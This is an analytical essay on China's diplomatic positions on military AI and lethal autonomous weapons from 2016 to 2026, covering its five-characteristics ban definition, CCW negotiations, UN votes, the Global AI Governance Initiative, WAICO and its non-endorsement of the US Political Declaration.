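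The main restatements of the 2021 paper omit one of its most testable phrases, the request that people be able to suspend weapons at any time. The April 2025 document, the white paper's passage on military AI and Li Chijiang's statement in A Coruña in February 2026 all call for human control without repeating that request. China has not withdrawn it, and China (2025), the working paper for the CCW, still cites the 2021 paper as a statement of its proposals. The working paper's own summary of China's views on military AI mentions neither human control nor absolute advantage. This is probably because the summary is short, since the white paper was published on the working paper's date and does call for human control.

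The State Council Information Office's white paper also gives a reason for human control, which is "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Communist Party has good reason to want weapons that never act without orders, so this part of the position is easy to believe. But a weapon can be authorized to choose its own targets, so even a sincere wish for this kind of control would be little evidence that China wants a person to approve each attack.

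The newer texts also contain promises about China's own conduct. The white paper says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence says China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning intelligentization, not spying. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang repeated both promises and called intelligentization a major trend in armed forces worldwide, according to Geopolitechs's translation. In June 2026 Shen called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The 2021 paper had mentioned widespread concern about "even weaponization of AI".

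A country can modernise its forces without joining an arms race, for example by stopping at a level it has announced in advance, but China has not announced one for AI. The white paper says that Chinese modernisation follows global military trends and national security needs. In practice, that means paying attention to what rivals build, which is how arms races usually work. The white paper's promise not to join a nuclear arms race names spending, quantity and scale as measures, but the promise about AI has no measure, so it is hard to see what would break it.

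Li also promised that China would "maintain policy transparency". The white paper's section on nuclear weapons argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present and calls the no-first-use pledge the most practical measure of transparency. If China takes the same view of AI, policy transparency would consist mostly of further statements, without figures on what the PLA has bought or tested.

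Five years of repetition make it more credible that this is China's settled diplomatic position. Negotiators can expect Chinese delegates to accept a general sentence on human control and to resist one that endorses export controls. A reversal would also be more embarrassing now that the Defence Ministry has criticised the Pentagon in the same terms. Repetition is much weaker evidence of what the PLA will do, because the parts China repeats most often are also the hardest to check.

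In 2021 China asked every country to regulate military AI by tiers, set up a system of accountability and train operators. It could publish the PLA's own rules on these points without waiting for a treaty, which would give outsiders something to compare with its weapons and exercises. The white paper "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system for military AI but doesn't say whether China has one.

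## Which autonomous weapons would China ban?

In 2016, China called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Under the definition it has used since 2018, a ban would cover only weapons that have all five specified characteristics. Few if any of the weapons that armies are now building would meet this definition.

### How the position changed between 2016 and 2022

In its 2016 paper, China called for a new protocol to "fill the legal gap" it saw in existing law. It doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, and wrote that such a weapon could not judge proportionality, meaning whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. It said that holding anyone responsible for the weapon's actions would be difficult, and pointed out that governments' legal reviews of new weapons differ from state to state and are not binding.

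China's condition, which it has repeated ever since, was that states should first agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. It wanted a strict definition of the human role and dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase common among supporters of a ban, as vague. The criticism was fair, but China's own demand for "human control" in 2021 was no more exact.

In April 2018 China seemed to take two positions within days, which Kania (2018) compared in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China first submitted a paper that listed the five characteristics but no longer called for a protocol. In it, China asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply, and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might hold back AI. Then, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the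 use of "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only".

Under a ban on use alone, a country could still design these weapons, build thousands and train its soldiers to operate them. It would break the ban only by using them in war, when its enemies would have little time to respond. Such a ban has respectable precedents, though, including the blinding-laser protocol that China took as its model, which forbids using or transferring the lasers but not developing or producing them.

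Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) combined the five characteristics with the call for a treaty. It proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. The paper no longer explicitly limited the ban to use, and it referred to an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". But it again cited the blinding-laser protocol as the example, so the ban might still have covered little more than use.

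China had also come to view autonomy in weapons more favourably. In 2016 it warned that autonomous weapons would make wars cheaper and more frequent. In 2022 it wrote that autonomy helps weapons survive on the battlefield and complete their missions, and that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

### The five characteristics

In the 2022 paper, an unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

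1. **Lethality.** It carries a sufficient lethal charge or other means of killing.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes in or controls the task at any point while the weapon carries it out.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can end the operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities to a degree that exceeds human expectations.

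China proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four would not be banned. The paper also describes the list as "not limited to" these five, and if a weapon had to meet a sixth condition, the ban would cover even fewer weapons.

The fourth characteristic removes much of the point of a new treaty, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. In 2016 China wanted a protocol partly because machines might confuse soldiers with civilians, but since 2018 the ban it supports would cover only weapons that attack indiscriminately. A drone that recognises tanks reasonably well but sometimes mistakes a tractor for one would be outside the ban.

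The fifth, evolution, is hard to apply at all because engineers, commanders and diplomats may have quite different expectations of what a learning machine will do. China evidently saw the problem, since it encouraged states to develop more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

China's description of an acceptable weapon is much more demanding. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. If China wanted to ban every weapon that fell short of this standard, its position would be among the strictest of any military power. But the phrase "all of the five" suggests a narrower ban. In Mako's reading for the Lieber Institute, China would likewise tolerate any weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics, as long as people have some "appropriate" involvement. China's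 paper does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither description. Even for acceptable weapons, China would let each country choose its own safeguards.

### Four weapons that escape the ban

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. The hypothetical munition here searches for armoured vehicles by itself, and its operator can recall it until the last few seconds. The table compares it with the same munition without a recall function, a supervised swarm and an ordinary landmine.

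| Weapon | Lethal? | No human control during the task? | Impossible to stop? | Kills regardless of target? | Evolves beyond expectations? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with recall | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No | No |
| The same munition without recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone swarm with one supervisor | Yes | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Ordinary landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

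The recall function is enough to keep the first munition outside the ban. An enemy could prevent recall by jamming the radio link, but China did not explain whether that would make the weapon count as unstoppable. Even without a recall function, the munition would fall outside the ban because it looks for a particular kind of target and its software does not change in flight.

The swarm is a harder case for anyone who cares about human control. Two hundred drones might divide the targets among themselves while one operator watches a screen and can order them all to stop. If every drone picked a target within the same minute, the operator would have an average of 0.3 seconds to consider each one. This supervision would be close to meaningless, yet a human would be present and could end the attack. Even if the swarm learned during the mission in ways that surprised its makers, it would have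 only two of the five characteristics.

China would probably call the landmine automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it has asked experts to make since 2016. A different CCW protocol already restricts mines. The comparison is still useful. A buried mine kills whoever steps on it, even if the soldier who laid it is hundreds of kilometres away, but it does not learn.

A government could exempt almost any new weapon from the ban by adding a stop command. It would lose little by giving up the remaining weapons, because a machine that nobody can stop, that fires regardless of target and that develops unexpected abilities would endanger the army that launched it.

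### Kania's and Mako's readings

On the day the delegation announced its support for a ban in 2018, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania thought the coincidence showed that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The two announcements did not formally conflict, since a ban on use would have allowed the contest. Kania called China's position "strategic ambiguity" because the diplomats could side with the countries that wanted a ban while the armed forces kept their options open.

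Kania also found a much broader definition in the PLA's dictionary of military terms. The 2011 edition defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The loitering munition in the table would fit that definition. Soldiers and diplomats may define terms for different purposes, and the dictionary entry was not part of a proposed ban. Still, the PLA evidently had a term for the weapons that most of the debate is about, and China's diplomats chose to describe a much rarer kind.

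Kania suggested two possible motives. One is legal warfare, the PLA's term for using law to restrict an opponent and make it appear in the wrong. The other is that a campaign against "killer robots" puts more pressure on democratic governments, whose voters can object to what their armies buy. Both are plausible, but the evidence for them in 2018 was circumstantial.

The same article makes a good argument that China might hold back. The PLA concentrates authority at the top and hesitates to give its own officers much freedom, so it has little reason to give that freedom to machines. Kania therefore doubted that the PLA would use fully autonomous weapons in battle. It could be content with a human supervisor who can stop the weapon, which is all that China's definition requires.

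By March 2026, when Mako wrote for the Lieber Institute, China had left the five characteristics unchanged for eight years. Mako described the position as comfortable for Beijing, with "little risk", because the threshold excludes many of the weapons China is developing. Using those weapons might still break the laws of war, for example if they failed to recognise civilians in a crowded street. It could then be hard to establish who was responsible, since "appropriate" human involvement might mean very little. Mako expected no real move towards stricter rules without outside pressure, and saw none coming.

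The definition in China's own text is plainly narrow, but China's motives for choosing it are less certain. A government that wanted to protect its weapons programmes would choose such a definition, but so might one that thought only a very small ban had any chance of adoption under the CCW's consensus rule.

The United States and Russia have opposed binding rules more openly than China, and both proposed a code of conduct instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Israel, France and the United Kingdom also rejected a ban in 2018. Even a narrow treaty would have gone further than anything these governments were offering. But China could safely offer one because it knew that other powers were likely to refuse.

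### The case for agreeing on definitions first

China has a serious argument for settling definitions first. States need to know which weapons a treaty covers before they can work out what they would have to scrap and what inspectors should look for. In 2022 China added that much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a wider discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. It wanted to leave out surveillance drones, for instance, because autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it plays no part in killing. The blinding-laser protocol is a good precedent for this approach because it covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, not the many other military uses of lasers.

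Insisting on definitions can also postpone a treaty indefinitely, especially where one country can block agreement. States often settle definitions during negotiations, when they can see how each wording would affect them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, made this argument in November 2026. They wanted to deal with the open questions while negotiating a protocol rather than repeat the same discussions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

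By then, China's first condition had largely been met. On 4 September 2026 the GGE agreed to define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator, and can cause death. The definition excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the moment. It does not require that the weapon be unstoppable, indiscriminate or capable of learning. Both loitering munitions in the table would meet this definition if they chose their own targets, and so would the swarm.

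China could have blocked the GGE's definition, which is much broader than its own, but it joined the consensus. This is some evidence against the view that China uses definitions only to delay. The concession was limited, however, because the GGE's definition covers the weapons that states will discuss, not the ones they will ban. China can accept it and still use its own five characteristics to decide which weapons it would ban.

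The agreed text also says that states should limit the kinds of target, the duration of an operation and the area in which the weapon works, and, as far as feasible, make it possible to switch the weapon off. But according to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC pointed out that the experts had not agreed on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of law. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

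China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in 2025 that it would back a binding instrument once conditions were "mature". According to Mako, this meant that states must agree on the scope of regulation as well as on definitions. They had still not agreed on the scope in the autumn of 2026, so China could truthfully say that its conditions remained unmet. It is odd to require this agreement beforehand, because the scope of a ban is the main thing that states would be negotiating.

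### The votes at the United Nations

China abstained on the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It abstained again on 6 November 2025, when 156 states in the First Committee voted to ask the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution, as Mako noted for the Lieber Institute.

The next resolution more directly called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The First Committee approved it on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no. China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

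| First Committee vote | In favour | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The October vote is the more informative of the two. The experts had agreed on a definition eight weeks earlier, and the resolution sent the matter to the CCW, the forum China prefers. Three weeks before the vote, Sun Xiaobo told the same committee that weapons "must remain under human control" and listed "differentiated regulation" among China's principles, China Daily reported. If China was waiting only for a shared definition and the right forum, it had little reason left to withhold a yes vote.

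A desire for good reputation alone doesn't explain the abstention either. The resolution was non-binding and certain to pass, so China could easily have pleased the 163 states that supported it by voting in favor. It may have wanted to avoid casting a vote that others could later cite against it, or to avoid isolating Russia further. In either case, China seems to have wanted to avoid endorsing even a recommendation.

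### The Review Conference of November 2026

In a working paper a year before the conference, China (2025) asked the parties to use the conference to "decide on the way forward". The parties arrived in Geneva with very different ideas about what that way should be. The proposals below come from the 日本時事新聞 report.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
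| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee on the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | A document whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

At a preparatory meeting in September, the week after the experts finished, China's delegate had welcomed their report and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also expressed hope that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. Those negotiations were about the mandate, so China was not asking for negotiations on a treaty.

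At the same meeting, Austria said a mandate to negotiate was vital, while Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. China took neither side in its brief statement. It asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but it would have known that the need for Russia's agreement probably ruled out a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

A summary of the Guardian's reporting suggests that China went further in November, listing it alongside European and NATO states among those expressing support or willingness for a protocol. That would count against a purely sceptical reading, because a government interested only in protecting its own weapons could have sided with Russia or stayed quiet. But the account is secondhand, and "willingness" might mean only China's usual support for a treaty when conditions are mature. China had abstained on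 a call for negotiations three weeks before the conference ended.

Nobody seems to have held China chiefly responsible for the outcome. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, does not mention China among the obstacles. As 日本時事新聞 noted, the conference's final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons, so it does not show whether China was among them. When decisions need consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet and let another government block it.

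China will have to be more specific in the next round of talks, which opens on 1 March 2027. By 2028 the experts must recommend whether their document should become a binding protocol. If China supported a protocol covering weapons outside its five characteristics, such as a munition that chooses its own targets and cannot be recalled, it would accept a limit on weapons an army might actually want.

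## What does the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative say about military AI?

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), makes eleven proposals in about 920 words, with one 25-word sentence about armed forces. In that sentence, at the end of the third proposal, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field.

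This request concerns an attitude rather than an action, so nobody could show that a government had broken it. In 2021, China had made stricter requests, asking countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. The Initiative contains neither request. The phrase "human control" does appear, but as a duty of "R&D entities", in a sentence about explainable AI and accurate data. A weapons laboratory might count as such an entity, though nothing in the surrounding text suggests that China had one in mind. The original Chinese text, available on a local government website, is no stricter about armed forces than the translation.

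Xi's statements carry more authority than an ambassador's paper, yet on military AI his text makes the vaguer request.

The Foreign Ministry did not treat the military sentence as important either. On the day of Xi's speech, its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed the "core components", including risk-based testing, a UN institution and help for developing countries, but left out the military sentence. Five days later, however, China (2023) sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General under agenda items that included information security and the Biological Weapons Convention as well as sustainable development. China's diplomats therefore did connect the Initiative with international security, at least formally.

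### What each audience heard

Xi spoke at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many are developing countries with little AI industry, and much of the Initiative would appeal to them. China declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It asked for developing countries to receive more representation and practical assistance, and for AI technologies to be made available on open-source terms.

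Other passages were aimed at Washington, although China named no country. A year earlier, the United States had restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In the Initiative, China opposed "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Both are firmer versions of the complaint about "man-made barriers" in the 2021 paper.

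In the English text, China opposes using AI technologies to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The Chinese wording here is a little more pointed because it refers to using *superiority* in AI technology for these purposes, which directs the criticism at whichever country is ahead.

Two weeks after Xi's speech, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks* (Lawless, 2023) reported that the American vice president, Kamala Harris, wanted governments to address "the full spectrum" of AI risks as well as the existential ones. China attended and signed the summit's declaration. It had already published the Initiative, so it could arrive with its own programme, and the proposals on testing and traceable AI would have sounded familiar to the British hosts.

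The Initiative's audience also included Chinese officials. Within weeks of its release, one official was treating it both as guidance for civilian engineers and as something to publicise abroad. In early November 2023, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, spoke at an event for the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, Gao suggested using the Initiative as a guiding framework for new standards, making it a key part of international exchanges and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions".

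The Initiative offers the least guidance to armed forces. Its clause on the equal right to develop and use AI has no exception for military purposes, so a government could cite it to defend a weapons programme.

### The case for positioning

Developing countries hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. If they come to see export controls on AI as unfair, the United States will find it harder to defend its own. China can win their sympathy fairly easily because it already produces the training, software and open models they want. Sharing these also helps China build support for a rule against such controls, which would benefit it directly as the main target of the American ones.

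China would probably also gain influence over technical standards. A country that adopts Chinese standards may find it easier to buy Chinese systems and harder to switch to others. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, described China's later proposal for an international AI organisation as a challenge to Western dominance. According to the magazine's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

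On this reading, the military sentence makes China sound responsible without committing the PLA to anything. The evidence for positioning is strong, because Chinese officials openly said they wanted to promote the Initiative and build support among developing countries. But that goal does not explain why China abstained, a few weeks after Xi's speech, on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which many of those countries supported. China offered developing countries access to technology but was much less willing to join them in calling for limits on weapons.

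### Why a worried government might do the same

A Chinese government that was sincerely worried about AI would also want the rules to come from a body it belonged to. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose AI principles have shaped much of the Western debate. If China left the rules to those groups, it could only accept or reject the result. The UN is the obvious alternative for any government in that position.

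China's complaint about representation is also fair. In November 2026 the *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that AI governance lags well behind the technology and seriously underrepresents developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had made a similar point that July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

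Other countries also wanted a larger role for the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, supported fair access, while Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the new bodies.

The reply has weaknesses. Western governments included China in some of their efforts. Britain invited it to the Bletchley summit, and earlier in 2023 China had endorsed the document from the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Also, although China supported talks in 2023 "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, less than two years later it proposed a separate organisation, which now has its headquarters in Shanghai.

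China might answer that the UN moves slowly and that the new organisation is meant to support it. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the Initiative, which makes it hard to describe as an attack on the UN. Still, a country that proposes, hosts and helps fund an organisation will usually have more say there than in a UN agency. Even if China's concern about AI is sincere, it could be about unsafe civilian models, and we would learn little from it about which weapons China is prepared to give up.

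### From the Initiative to the Shanghai organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan has thirteen points on subjects such as digital infrastructure, data, energy use, common standards and safety testing, but none is devoted to armed forces.

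Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives WAICO's purpose as international cooperation and governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of NATO or the European Union.

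SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions a military task, nor does the Foreign Ministry's.

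| Text or body | Date | Main tasks | Military content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Principles for developing and governing AI | One sentence, on attitude |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Infrastructure, data, standards, safety testing | None of its thirteen points |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Assess AI's risks and opportunities; hold policy talks | None in the aims that Xinhua reported |
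| WAICO | Signed July 2026 | Training, industrial cooperation, technical standards | None in the aims that the Foreign Ministry, SESEC and RCC list |

WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He promised that China would help get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, Xinhua reported.

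China also still uses the original Initiative. In November 2025, it submitted the document to a UN commission on science and technology for development as its contribution on innovation "in the age of AI" (China, 2025).

### What the missing military remit means

Governments often keep civilian and military AI apart. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and few people take that as proof that Europe is hiding something. Armies, arms manufacturers and disarmament lawyers have their own specialists and forums. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how AI spread across many of these forums' agendas in 2025, when talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York.

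China also discusses military AI elsewhere. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, a statement of China's general security policy, addressed the subject eight months before Xi announced the AI initiative. In November 2026 Xi discussed it directly with President Trump, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how human involvement would work in practice. So WAICO's lack of a military remit is poor evidence that China wants to avoid the subject altogether.

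There may be a diplomatic reason for the omission too. WAICO's members disagree about autonomous weapons. Brazil wants to negotiate a binding protocol, while Russia and Belarus have voted against a call for negotiations. A government trying to launch a new organisation would have good reason to avoid that dispute. China also has less reason to want limits agreed in WAICO because they would not bind the United States.

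Because of the omission, these institutions can't be counted as evidence of restraint. The Initiative, the action plan and WAICO may show a growing Chinese commitment to control civilian AI, but after three years their record on armed forces is still the one sentence from 2023.

China has invested much more in the Initiative's other promises. At the 2026 conference Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In signalling terms, the training is an instalment cost and the work of founding WAICO is a sunk cost. Both make it believable that China wants to lead on AI governance and to help countries that may support it in return. They don't show that China will restrain its military use of AI, because a government that planned to use AI in war without limits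 could make the same investments.

Some of that help could also reach armies. Software and skills that improve a factory or a port may also be useful for military logistics or drones. WAICO's members include Russia, which is at war in Ukraine, and Myanmar, whose armed forces are fighting a civil war. SESEC and RCC describe no rule on the military use of what members receive. Such a rule would be a natural place to start if China wanted to apply its own 2021 request to limit the spread of military AI. WAICO's Council can set up working groups as it sees fit, so it could draft the rule without amending the founding agreement.

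## Why did China not join the US declaration?

On 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, China endorsed a call for the responsible use of military AI. The same day, the United States published a separate Political Declaration, which China has never joined. The two are easy to confuse, and some websites wrongly list China as an endorser of the US declaration. The November 2023 list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names 45 governments besides the United States, and China is not among them.

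The refusal needs explaining because much of the declaration resembles what China had itself asked for in 2021.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version set out twelve practices for armed forces, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* printed in full. American officials had adapted them largely from principles that the Pentagon and NATO already used. By late October, the United States had still not announced any endorsers, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law.

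On 1 November Vice President Harris announced that about thirty states had endorsed a revised text. By March 2024, when the State Department held the first meeting of endorsing states, 54 had endorsed it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The United States has since lost interest. In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, wrote of the declaration's training work in the past tense and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

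The final *Political Declaration* contains ten measures. States should keep their AI within the laws of war, for example through legal reviews, and have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications". They should also train users, define what each system is for and test it throughout its life. Endorsing states promise to carry out these measures and release "appropriate information" about how they have done so.

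| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of, and stay involved in, all actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Human judgement | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel exercise "appropriate care" |
| Shutting systems down | Build in the ability to disengage or deactivate them | Adopt appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as an example |
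| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | Nothing |
| Audits | Make methods and data auditable | Make them transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defence staff |
| Trusting machines too much | Nothing | Train people to guard against it |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, regretted the loss of the nuclear clause but considered the other changes he discussed minor or improvements. He did not discuss the new wording on deactivation and human judgement, which made the text weaker and easier to sign.

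The nuclear clause matters most for understanding China's refusal. The United States removed it during the negotiations, before any other state had publicly endorsed the declaration. According to Depp, it did so because many prospective signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing on rules for them. The final text did not mention nuclear decisions, so China was not rejecting human control over them by staying out. China could have welcomed the February version during the nine months it stood, but no other government publicly did so either.

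There is separate evidence that China was unwilling to make the nuclear promise at the time. In September 2024, GZERO Media recalled a White House disclosure that China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed a narrower version of that principle. The White House's account, rather than China's absence from the declaration, is therefore the evidence to cite for China's earlier reluctance.

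### How much the American and Chinese texts share

| Subject | China's 2021 position paper | Political Declaration, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Obey them and reduce civilian harm | Obey them, and consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Responsibility | Hold people responsible | Keep a responsible human chain of command; senior officials oversee high-consequence uses |
| Training | Train operators | Train those who use AI or approve its use |
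| Control of weapons | Keep relevant weapons under human control; try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time | Adopt safeguards, such as being able to deactivate systems that misbehave |
| Reliability | Avoid premature use; regulate by tier | Define each system's uses and test it rigorously |
| Strategy | Do not seek absolute military advantage or use AI to pursue hegemony | Nothing |
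| Trade in technology | Remove "man-made barriers" | Nothing |
| Openness | Nothing specific | Announce the commitment and release "appropriate information" |
| Future rules | A universal regime based on broad consensus | Further measures that the endorsing states choose |

The first five rows overlap a good deal. China's wording on weapons is stricter, since the final declaration does not require human control. A weapon that picked its own targets could comply as long as it had been tested and an officer was accountable for its use. The American text is more useful to an engineer because "explicit, well-defined uses" is easier to turn into a specification than "prudent" development.

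The grammar also differs, and this may matter more. In the declaration, unlike in China's paper, endorsing states say what they *will* do. By joining, China would have promised to apply a list of specific measures to the PLA.

Even so, joining would have required little of China. Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the declaration adds nothing to a state's legal obligations and that its clause on audits gives outsiders no right to inspect. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration. They also quote an American fact sheet saying that it preserves states' ability to "responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain". The United States wrote the text to fit what its forces were already doing, and China could probably have signed it without cancelling any PLA programmes.

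### One endorsement in three summits

The call to action that China endorsed in The Hague was very undemanding. In its 25 points, governments encouraged states to write national strategies, share good practices and do more research, and agreed to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions (REAIM, 2023). They also noted that an army might fall behind by adopting AI too slowly and cause accidental harm by adopting it too early. Fifty-seven governments supported the call, according to the American Society of International Law's article. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited.

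In September 2024 the summit moved to Seoul. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported that China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue but did not support the resulting Blueprint for Action. Sixty-one of the more than ninety states represented did support it, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

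The REAIM (2024) blueprint went beyond the Hague text in ways that China had reason to dislike. It revived the nuclear clause from the first American draft, word for word, and added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition probably made the clause more acceptable to the non-nuclear states that had resisted it in 2023. The clause used a Western formula, which the United States, Britain and France had included in a joint working paper in August 2022, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. It also covers "all actions critical to informing" a nuclear decision, which might include the analysis of early-warning data as well as the order to fire.

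The blueprint's sixth paragraph called for strong controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. It did not define the term, and China, already subject to American chip controls, could expect to be counted among them. China had asked for limits on proliferation in 2021, but it had also demanded an end to man-made barriers. Another paragraph acknowledged the Political Declaration by name, so China would have given the American text some recognition by endorsing the blueprint.

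China did not say which passage it objected to, if any. The day after the summit, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, listed the country's principles of AI governance and said they were well recognised by other parties, according to remarks published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fox News (2024) noted that she gave no reason for the refusal.

The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, came close to testing whether these passages were why China had declined. The hosts' text, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), left out nuclear weapons, irresponsible actors and the American declaration. It noted two General Assembly resolutions and the work of the GGE, and it supported technology cooperation with developing countries, "recognizing existing asymmetries". China declined again, although this text was closer to its preferences.

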